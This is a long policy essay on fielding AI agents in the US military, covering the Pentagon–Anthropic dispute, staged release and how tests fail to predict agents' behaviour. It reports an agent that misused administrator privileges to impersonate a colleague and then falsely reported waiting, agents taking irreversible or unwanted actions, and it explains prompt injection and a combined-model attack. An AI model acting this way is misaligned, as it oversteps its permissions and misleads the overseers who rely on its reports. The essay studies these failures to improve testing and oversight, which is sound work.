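The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions that the military would have to request by calling the company in real time. If so, it was a bad offer, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a software company to answer a call. Elected governments also have a much better claim than executives to decide how a country fights. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, said the limits covered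 broad areas of use rather than operations, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company may refuse to sell its product for a job it thinks the product cannot do safely.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a risk and the second treats it as essential to national security. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon.

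Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government later narrowed that ban to defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

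Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts have split over them. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by adversaries. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during operations, or that the model might drift. Lin found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model at all and that deployed models do not change by themselves. These findings refute the sabotage theory, but they do not rule out drift in an agent that has its own memory.

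On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under a 2018 procurement law about the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority said the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

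Both rulings stand (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the rest of the government may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

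For now, a supplier that tries to impose its own limits takes a serious risk. Seventeen former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, warned the court about this in October. They wrote that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They are right about the incentive, but the Pentagon also has a fair interest in not depending on software that may refuse a lawful task.

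A supplier's refusal is a weak kind of pause, because only the government can pause a function across every supplier. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from trying another company's. By 1 May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other technology companies for its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

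### Seven months to remove Claude

Hegseth's order was an exclusion rather than a pause, because it set no condition for Claude's return. It is still the best public evidence of how quickly the Pentagon can stop using a model. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and Central Command used Claude to help generate targets from the first day of the attack. The phase-out allowed this, so the order had no visible effect on the use that most worries critics of military AI.

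Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. According to Breaking Defense, a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer in early March moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo in April moved it to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Contractors had to search their software for Anthropic products, including any hidden inside other companies' products.

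On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Palantir's Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

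Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the work around it takes much longer. The replacement needs security approval, engineers have to reconnect each tool, and users have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, expects people to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor makes different ones. Pausing one model can therefore increase the risk of error for a while, even if the replacement is better on average.

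Seven months probably overstates the technical difficulty, since some of the delay was slow paperwork and the Pentagon was fighting a war. But in March Kahn described Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting by itself. An agent with its own memory and permission to use other systems should be harder to replace.

### The June withdrawal

In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its newest models without a phase-out. On 12 June, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), restricting use by nationality was too difficult, so the company switched both models off for all customers. Older models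 such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted.

The government did not publish the order. Anthropic said the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. On 30 June the department lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and access began to return the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

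The order was about who could use a commercial product, not about military agents, but it shows how a sudden pause on one model would affect a headquarters. Suppose a command loses the model its planning agents are built on, perhaps the day before it has to run a campaign. If engineers have already tried the agents on an older model, that model might take over. If they haven't, the staff must choose between an untested substitute and planning by hand, which is possible only if the command still has enough officers who know how. A command that cut its planning staff because the agents were so productive would have the fewest options.

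There are hints of this in the removal of Claude, even with months of notice. Parameter, a minor news site and a weak source, reported that some Pentagon staff had gone back to working through data in Excel. Michael conceded that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, and now wants several. Having several protects a command if it loses one model, but not if the Pentagon suspends target recommendation altogether, because then every model stops and only trained people can do the work. Advocates of a pause therefore have a practical reason to want regular exercises without agents, since a commander will find it much easier to switch an agent off knowing that the staff can manage alone.

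### Does a pause ever end?

Advocates of rapid deployment object that a temporary pause tends to become permanent. No test can show that an agent will never make a serious mistake, so a cautious official can always ask for another. The official will be blamed if an approved agent contributes to a bad strike, but probably not if forces miss a warning that a delayed agent might have given. Models also change so often that the Pentagon could replace one just as testers finish evaluating it.

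The usual reply to the concern that a pause would become permanent is to write down the restart condition before the pause begins. The condition should state what the agent must do, how well it must do it, whose tests will be used, and who decides. The agent should be compared with the staff's own performance, since requiring perfection would keep it out forever.

For example, a command could pause target recommendation until testers are 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than one in 100 conflicts between records, such as the clinic's two place names. The agent passes if it handles 299 such cases without a miss, because an agent that missed exactly 1% would get through all 299 less than 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). At 20 cases a day, the test takes 15 working days. A limit of one miss in 1,000 would require 2,995 cases without a miss, or about seven months at the same pace.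 The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee. Even so, the people who write the condition largely decide how long the pause will last, and they can estimate this in advance.

In the seven-month version, the test results would be out of date before the test ended if the Pentagon adopted each new commercial model within 30 days. To avoid this, the command would have to keep using one model for targeting while other offices adopted newer ones, which Hegseth's 30-day rule seems to allow.

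The June withdrawal shows that a pause can end quickly, in this case after 19 days. It is weaker evidence for written conditions, because the government published none when it imposed the controls. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to settle and could do so by making promises. A pause on targeting agents would need months of work from testers, who may have neither the money nor access to the system. The written condition should therefore name the office that must run the tests and the budget that pays for them. Without those, the objection is sound, and the pause could last until someone loses patience and lifts it without new evidence.

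## The case for releasing agents in stages

People who favour staged release would begin with tasks where mistakes do little harm. They accept that advocates of speed have a good case for fielding an agent that drafts contracts, and that advocates of a pause have a good case for holding back one that proposes strikes.

### Small trials and cheap errors

The best argument for stages is that a faulty agent does harm every time it fails, while developers learn less from each new failure. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 200 uses. Twenty people who each use it five times a day will see a mistake about every two days, which is often enough for developers to find the cause. Two thousand people will see 50 a day, but developers will learn little from the fiftieth that they didn't learn from the first few. While nobody knows the error rate, releasing the agent to the smaller group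 lets developers learn most of what they would from the larger one, with a hundredth of the harm.

Starting with a small group works only for finding common faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, the small group would take almost three years to encounter it, on average, while the large group would take ten days. Finding rare faults therefore requires wide use at some point, preferably on tasks where people can easily undo a mistake.

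The order of tasks matters as much as the number of users. A command could first test the targeting agent that missed the clinic on old cases in which investigators already know what each building was. Next, the agent could process live intelligence while analysts work as usual and never see its list. In these two steps no error can reach a commander, and many errors will show up as differences between two lists. Analysts could then look at the agent's options after writing their own, and they would start from the agent's list only in the last step. The drawback is that people do the work twice for a while.

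### Kane and Chaudhry's proposals

Releasing agents in stages requires someone to produce the evidence, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has neglected this. They write that the Pentagon was right to clear away old barriers but did only half the job, because it never built the capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly. They do not call for a pause, although Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

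They list five obstacles. The department has too few machine-learning engineers, and a new one waits most of a year for a security clearance. Its own computing facilities take six to 18 months to accredit. Its contracts often don't give it the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Authorizations are also slow, and none of the department decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting one in under six months.

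The fifth shortage, evaluation, matters most for a staged release. The department relies on benchmarks that vendors supply, and both offices that could test independently have lost staff. In Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects with 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts. Those are the latest public figures, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed. Because they measure object recognition, they are weak evidence about agents built on language models.

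Kane and Chaudhry first propose making the building of this missing capacity its own pace-setting project, with a single leader from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office, a budget, and a monthly review by the research chief. The leader would report engineers hired and cleared, computing power delivered and data rights secured, rather than milestones. If the project had not moved money to these needs within two years, they say, Hegseth should ask Congress for dedicated funds.

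Kane and Chaudhry's second proposal separates security accreditation from capability evaluation. Accreditation would be provisional by default for models that change often, with continuous monitoring. Capability evaluation would stay independent however fast accreditation became, and would establish whether the system does what the vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. They write that a model that has never demonstrated its accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

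Third, they want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Testers would compare each system with human analysts on classified operational data. They would also try to make it invent facts or obey instructions like those an enemy might hide in its sources, and repeat these tests with every new version. Other experiments would measure how carefully operators check a system's output when working at wartime speed. Congress has already authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for both.

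Kane and Chaudhry's proposals are sensible, but they create a problem for the period before the department has enough testers. They describe capability evaluation as a requirement that the department cannot relax and cannot currently staff. This implies that no new model should enter a targeting cell until the testers are in place, which amounts to a pause on new models for targeting. Yet they also promise that their proposals will not slow the pace-setting projects, which include Agent Network. They would do better to accept the pause openly.

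They also expect testing to speed up adoption by winning operators' trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly warns that severe cuts to the Pentagon's testing could discourage adoption. This year's war is evidence against that view, because Central Command relied on Maven from the first day even though, by Kane and Chaudhry's own account, nobody can say how many of its identifications were correct. The better reason to test is that testers may find errors before an operator acts on them.

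Advocates of staged release cite the Patriot air defence system. In 2003 Patriot batteries, running largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot had already been tested for decades, so the case mostly supports retesting when conditions change.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

In May 2026 six agencies from five countries published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The American agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The six agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and note that agents already support critical missions in defence.

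They sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In their example, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did it all. Design and configuration risks include poor separation between agents, which lets an intruder move from one to the next. Behaviour risks arise when an agent meets its goal in a way nobody wanted, for example by switching off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, as when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it. Accountability risks arise when so many agents contribute to a result that nobody can work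 out which one caused an error.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They recommend "progressive deployment", in which operators increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases and evaluate it continuously to decide when to widen or narrow its scope. People, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

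Read literally, the rule about sensitive tasks would exclude most of what Agent Network does. But the guidance is only advice, and the agencies do not specify what evidence would justify moving an agent beyond low-risk work. They also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If so, an organisation that follows the guidance strictly will keep its agents on low-risk work until the methods improve.

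Sorting tasks by risk can also be harder than it looks. In August the Australian Signals Directorate described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request, and could not undo the removal. Managing a place on a waiting list sounds harmless. A command therefore has to rate an agent by everything it can change, as well as by what people ask it to do.

### Task Force Lexington

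US Army Cyber Command is the clearest public example of staging. In August its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed a team called Task Force Lexington, which had been building agents since April. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that the team has eight to ten soldiers and civilians and took about 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows.

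Each agent does a job that people in the cyber force would recognise. Some are data engineers or developers, some examine individual computers, and some act as attackers to test the Army's defences. The command also uses 17 "agentic mission elements", and agents search the Pentagon's network every day. Simpler agents help to write situation reports. Eubank has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. This may also help with staging, since test results stay valid for longer when no outside company replaces the model every few months.

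An agent starts with a work role and a job qualification record, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). It trains to the same standard as a person and then goes on a mission with a human watching. When it makes a mistake, it learns the correct way and retrains. Leaders meet every day to set limits for the agents and to decide whether a human or an agent should be accountable for each risk. In August they were still assigning every risk to a human.

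By October the command was planning an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, and was using agents to run, defend and attack networks (MeriTalk (2026)). Supervisors were reviewing daily and weekly what agents could do alone, but Eubank said that all their work still had a human in the loop. So in six months the command had expanded the agents' tasks much more than their independence. This fits the Australian agency's later advice on cyber defence. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the agency's advice that autonomy should rise only as confidence and assurance mature.

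Cyber defence is a good place to try staged release because the Army can plant fake intrusions and count how many an agent finds. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the command has already moved one detection tool in steps, starting a 12-month pilot in production after the prototype detected malicious activity with 87% success. To decide whether to go further, analysts would also need the tool's false alarm rate, because a tool could detect every intrusion simply by flagging all activity.

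Eubank's public account gives no error rates and no written condition for letting an agent work alone, and the people who build the agents help to judge them too. The comparison with a soldier's qualification record is also imperfect. A soldier who can examine one kind of computer will probably cope with a similar one, but an agent's skill may carry over less reliably. Retraining an agent after a mistake changes it, so its earlier record no longer fully applies. The team could address this by rerunning all the old test cases after each retraining, which is easy with software but impractical with soldiers.

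The next stage will be harder. Under Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that both detect and respond to intruders on its networks. MeriTalk reported that the Army had chosen two companies from more than 100 submissions and expected to announce the awards on 16 October. The first awards cover autonomous responses within limits that a human operator sets. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, called this "something we haven't done".

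### British and NATO rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets rules for military projects that include AI, whatever their purpose, so it would apply to the planning assistant that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of harm. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks, a defence-wide body handles major ones, and severe or critical ones go to a top civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

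Several of the directive's rules would support releasing agents in stages, though it does not lay out stages itself. If a team changes the context in which it uses a system, it must re-examine how people control that system. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. Operators must withdraw a system that goes outside acceptable bounds until the right level of management has reviewed it. The ministry must not adopt an AI system if it is too hard to establish that the system is dependable.

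One weakness is that the rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. A team that counts an officer's review as a safeguard can give a targeting agent a lower rating, and so get it approved more easily, even if the officer has no time to review anything. The ministry limits this problem by giving special attention to AI in the use of force. The directive's cover note also calls it an "aiming point", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

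Each major defence organisation in Britain now has a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). This year the Defence AI Centre issued a handbook for practitioners. *AI and Defence*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, explains that the handbook treats assurance as a cycle and calls for records of the whole system as well as the model. The handbook's legal and ethical section was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

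Political pressure, however, favours speed. In a June letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the UK defence secretary and four senior military and civilian officials said that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries and that the Ministry of Defence would aim to provide frontier models at every classification level as soon as possible. The letter also commits the ministry to explore ways of rapidly evaluating any model with the government's AI Security Institute. So Britain, like the United States, is still building the capacity to test. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), faster buying will not supply that capacity, because telling whether an AI product works takes specialist judgement.

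NATO's six principles of responsible use require testing throughout a system's life and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But according to the alliance's 2024 strategy, NATO needs to know more about where it can find skilled testers and certification bodies.

Stages could also make cooperation between allies harder. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that allied machines can now work together even though their governments have not settled whose limits apply. If the United States allowed an agent to propose targets in operations while Britain allowed it only in exercises, a British officer in a joint headquarters might receive the agent's list through an American colleague. Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. Those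 declarations could also record the stage each country has approved.

### Do stages slow useful tools?

Advocates of speed object that attackers will not wait for defenders to complete each stage of a release. In April the Army simulated an Indo-Pacific crisis with technology executives to see how agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)). In such a crisis, attackers may take the network while an agent waits for an analyst's approval. Pugh warned in October against letting "potential fears" keep the Army from fully embracing the technology.

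A command can address much of this by staging individual actions rather than whole agents. If an agent wrongly disconnects a laptop, a technician can reconnect it in minutes, so the command could let the agent disconnect laptops without approval quite early. It could still require approval before the agent shuts down a server that supports air operations. Project Griffin's limits could work this way.

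How long a stage takes also depends on how often the task comes up. The earlier test of 299 cases without a miss would take the targeting agent 15 working days. An agent that sorts 2,000 security alerts a day could finish it in under four hours, provided that testers know the right answers. A headquarters that writes two campaign plans a year would need about 150 years. The objection is therefore strong for rare, large decisions, where a command would have to rely on wargames, accept weaker evidence or keep the agent in an advisory role.

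### Do stages become a formality?

Advocates of a pause worry, by contrast, that an agent that does well at summaries will then be allowed to propose targets, although success at the first task is poor evidence about the second. That is a fair criticism of any plan that gives agents new tasks based on their general record. The evidence has to come from the next task itself, which is why the agent would first do that task on live cases without anyone seeing the results. Such trials cannot show how commanders will react to the agent's list of targets, so the command would also need experiments like those that Kane and Chaudhry propose.

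Dependence is a more serious problem. In the cyber agencies' procurement example, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent and trust whatever it does. People come to rely on agents in the same way. By the time an agent reaches a gate, the officer who should decide whether it moves to the next stage may no longer have a practical way to refuse.

One remedy is to make each permission expire unless someone outside the unit renews it on fresh evidence, so that the agent goes back a stage if nobody acts. Another is to keep the first groups small, because one planning cell can return to its old methods far more easily than three regional commands can. Neither remedy will work reliably in a war. The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude after Hegseth had ordered it out, and a tester's bad report has much less authority than his order. The most important gate is therefore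 the last one before a staff gives up its old way of working.

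## Can tests predict how an agent will behave in service?

A gate in a staged release is useful only if the tests before it predict how the agent will behave after it. Richard and colleagues reviewed testing methods for agents in command and control. They conclude that tests can support narrow claims, such as that an agent cannot send an order without permission, but they found no public basis for the broad claim that an agent will work as intended throughout a headquarters.

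The review draws on official documents and on interviews with about a dozen people, chosen through personal contacts, who work on military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy. The documents tend to leave out the methods that staff at test ranges improvise, so the review probably misses some good practice.

### How a test supports a claim

Suppose testers give the planning assistant 200 practice campaigns, and 196 of its plans need no more fuel than the force has. That 98% success rate covers only those 200 runs, but the staff want to know whether next month's plan will leave ships short of fuel. To use the test result to predict this, the assurance case needs an argument that the test matched the real headquarters in its software, working conditions and campaigns, and that the fuel count measures something that matters.

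Testers of every military system have to infer how it will behave in service from a sample of cases, because they cannot try them all. They sort possible situations into classes in which the system should behave alike, and test some from each. If a classifier that finds trucks in videos works on 50 videos of snowy roads, it will probably work on the next one.

Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind testing practices, all of which are weaker for agents. Seven are about the system itself, and the other is that a human operator can supervise it. When these assumptions fail, an agent can pass every required test, with its paperwork complete, and still behave in ways its users don't expect.

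### Listing what could happen

Testers assume they can sort a system's behaviour into classes. Agents weaken this assumption because they combine their tools into new actions. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where to move units. One recommendation sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. Another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both belong to the class of single-unit reassignments, so a tester who samples one case from it may well pick the harmless one. Finer classes would help, but someone would have to think of the dangerous combination of unit and timing before the test.

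Testers also assume they know what information a system will receive, but an agent chooses what information to seek. The agent that maintains the naval task group's picture, for example, decides which radars, aircraft and sonars to query. If testers jam one ship's radar to see how the agent copes, it may query a patrol aircraft instead. If the picture then gets worse, they cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the choice of aircraft was the cause. The agent also judges where the gaps in the picture are, so it will not try to fill a gap it has missed.

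An enemy can hide a command in a document that an agent retrieves and hope that the agent obeys it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model reads instructions and information as the same kind of text. Checking each document's format will not stop it, because the hidden command can be an ordinary sentence.

A third assumption is that the system's connections to databases, tools and other systems stay the same as during testing. Agents can gain tools and sub-agents after testing ends. In Richard and colleagues' example, a country joins a coalition and plugs its own agent into the shared planning system. The new member has its own rules of engagement and limits on sharing secrets, though engineers may see the change as a routine connection. Because the tests covered a coalition without that member, they cannot show whether the system will respect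 those limits.

### An agent that keeps changing

Testers who repeat a trial assume that each repeat is a fresh sample of the same process. With an agent, early differences between runs can grow, as in the earlier case of the two staffs with different plans. Turning down the model's randomness does not fix this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with randomness set to zero wherever the model had that setting. All the models were still rather inconsistent, often succeeding at a task in one run and failing at it in another. One possible cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the developer's servers are.

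Memory also complicates repeated trials. If the planning assistant keeps its memory between trials, it has already seen the problem by the second one. Testers can wipe the memory to get clean repeats, but they are then testing an agent without the memory it will have when staff use it.

Testers also treat their results as current until someone declares a change, so they miss the drift that an agent's memory can cause. Richard and colleagues found that existing monitoring mostly covers changes in the incoming data, and much less changes in what an agent does with it. Corrections can also fail to reach everything an agent has stored. Suppose an officer tells the naval agent that a suspected patrol boat is a fishing vessel. The agent updates its main record but not a summary it wrote the night before, which a sub-agent relies on. A test of whether the agent accepts corrections would have to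 check that the correction reached every copy.

Finally, testers need a fixed objective to judge a system against, but agents break a broad goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events change. Suppose an agent that coordinates several levels of command moves port repairs ahead of bridge repairs. New intelligence may justify the switch, or the agent may have misread what the commander wanted. The instruction would be the same in both cases, so a tester who has only the instruction cannot tell which happened. Lower-level units then change their own plans to fit the instruction. Researchers have proposed measures of goal drift, but none is standard yet.

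### When sound parts make a bad plan

Armed forces usually test components before the assembled system, so that the later tests can concentrate on how the parts interact. This saves a lot of work if a component behaves much the same after assembly. In most software, engineers fix the format of what passes between two components, and testers can check it. But agents send each other text that they write as they work, so an agent may receive input that no tester gave it.

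One of the planning assistant's sub-agents might write a supply plan that needs a tanker in port on Tuesday, while another writes a strike plan that sends it to sea on Monday. Each plan is sound by itself, so testing either sub-agent alone would reveal no fault. Staff officers used to catch such clashes by talking to each other.

Testing each model's safety separately is also no substitute for testing the models in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each gave unsafe output in less than 3% of attempts when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. This was a deliberate attack outside any command post, so the figures give little indication of how often a headquarters would have trouble.

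The way a team of agents is arranged can greatly affect its reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could reach an agent by another route. Chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The planning assistant is arranged as a hierarchy, like nearly every military staff.

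### Errors over a long task

Long tasks worry testers because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and every step must succeed, an agent completes *N* steps with probability *p^N*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50), while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it about 95% of the time (0.999^50). The two would look almost identical in a test of 100 single steps, where the first would make about one mistake and the second would usually make none. Yet the first would fail the 50-step task about eight times as often.

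These figures are only illustrative. They assume that errors at different steps are independent and that a single error ruins the task, and real agents break both assumptions. Errors may cluster, for example. Suppose something confuses the 99% agent from the start in one run out of every 100, and it makes all its mistakes in those runs. It would then complete 99% of its 50-step tasks with the same error rate per step.

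Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), who work for the software company Postman, found a large difference of this kind in *APIFlow-Bench*. They tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks individually, which would predict a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because the test of a chain does not check every intermediate result. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that handles the early tasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones too.

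An agent can also perform worse when each task depends on its earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a study of 100 chains of software repairs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair began from correct code, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. Testers who always start from a clean state will therefore overrate an agent that must build on its own work in service. For the planning assistant, testers should include trials that begin from one of its own flawed plans.

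At a fixed error rate, positively correlated errors normally leave more runs with no errors at all than independent errors would, as in the example of one bad run in 100. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) states that positive correlation makes success on long tasks fall faster than the independent calculation predicts, but its derivation is wrong as it stands. Success falls below the prediction when an early mistake raises the error rate of later steps above the rate that testers measured.

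*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independent calculation as a useful starting point rather than an established law. It suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. An average success rate does not show a commander this pattern.

Whether an agent corrects its mistakes may matter as much as how often it makes them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. At each step, an agent that is on course has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects itself, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without such a failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about six in ten do. The numbers are invented, but testers can measure the real ones by planting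 errors and counting how many the agent corrects.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the most optimistic result. Its method splits a task into tiny steps and has the model answer each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each step has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 90% of the time, then with a required lead of eight votes the wrong answer wins about once in 43 million steps. A million-step task would finish without an error about 98% of the time. The required lead grows only slowly as the task gets longer.

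This shows that unreliable models can sometimes complete long tasks. However, voting works here because the wrong answers are scattered. In the clinic example, asking the same model repeatedly about the same outdated database would probably produce a large majority for the wrong answer. Many planning decisions also have no single right answer to vote for.

### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims that testers could try to support. Many of the methods come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in a command post, so the list is closer to a research programme than a set of finished tests. Four kinds of evidence look most useful.

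Developers of self-driving cars declare the weather, roads and speeds that a car can handle, and then test it within those limits. A command could likewise declare, for example, that the planning assistant drafts supply plans for up to ten ships in one region, uses four named databases, and cannot send orders. Testers could then sample campaigns within those limits and report how much of the declared range they had covered.

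A declaration like this is harder to write for war than for driving, because an enemy will look for conditions it doesn't cover. It may also disappoint a commander who wanted an assistant for the whole theatre. But staff can use it to recognise when they have gone beyond the evidence, which they can't do with a general score of 98%.

**Judging the agent's steps as well as its result.** A test that checks only an agent's final answer can miss what the agent did along the way. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It used its administrator privileges to rename its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A test that checked only whether the files arrived would record a failure but miss the renamed account.

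Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. This is encouraging for testers because a careful reading of the record could often have caught the error. But the study covered only failures, so it cannot show how many false alarms the same reading would raise in successful runs.

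Some trajectory checks are simple. For example, testers can check that the planning assistant queries the current supply database before it puts a fuel figure in a plan. They can apply that check to every run, however much the plans and their wording differ. It is harder to judge whether the assistant drew a sensible conclusion from what it found, and for that testers need an expert or a case with a known answer.

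The agent's final answer still needs its own check. Wan and colleagues examined failures on 20-task chains that at least one model could pass. In 77% of these failures, the agent had done the work correctly but reported the result wrongly or incompletely. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the nine simulated environments, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. The distinction would still matter to a headquarters, because an assistant that reserves the right amount of fuel but reports the wrong amount needs a different repair from one that reserves too little.

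Engineers can put a separate checker between the model and its tools to compare each action the model proposes with written rules before it happens. For the agent that moves units, one rule might forbid reassigning a screening force within six hours of an attack without the operations officer's approval. Testers can send thousands of forbidden requests straight to the checker, without waiting for the model to propose them. In some cases, engineers can also prove mathematically that the written rule forbids what it should.

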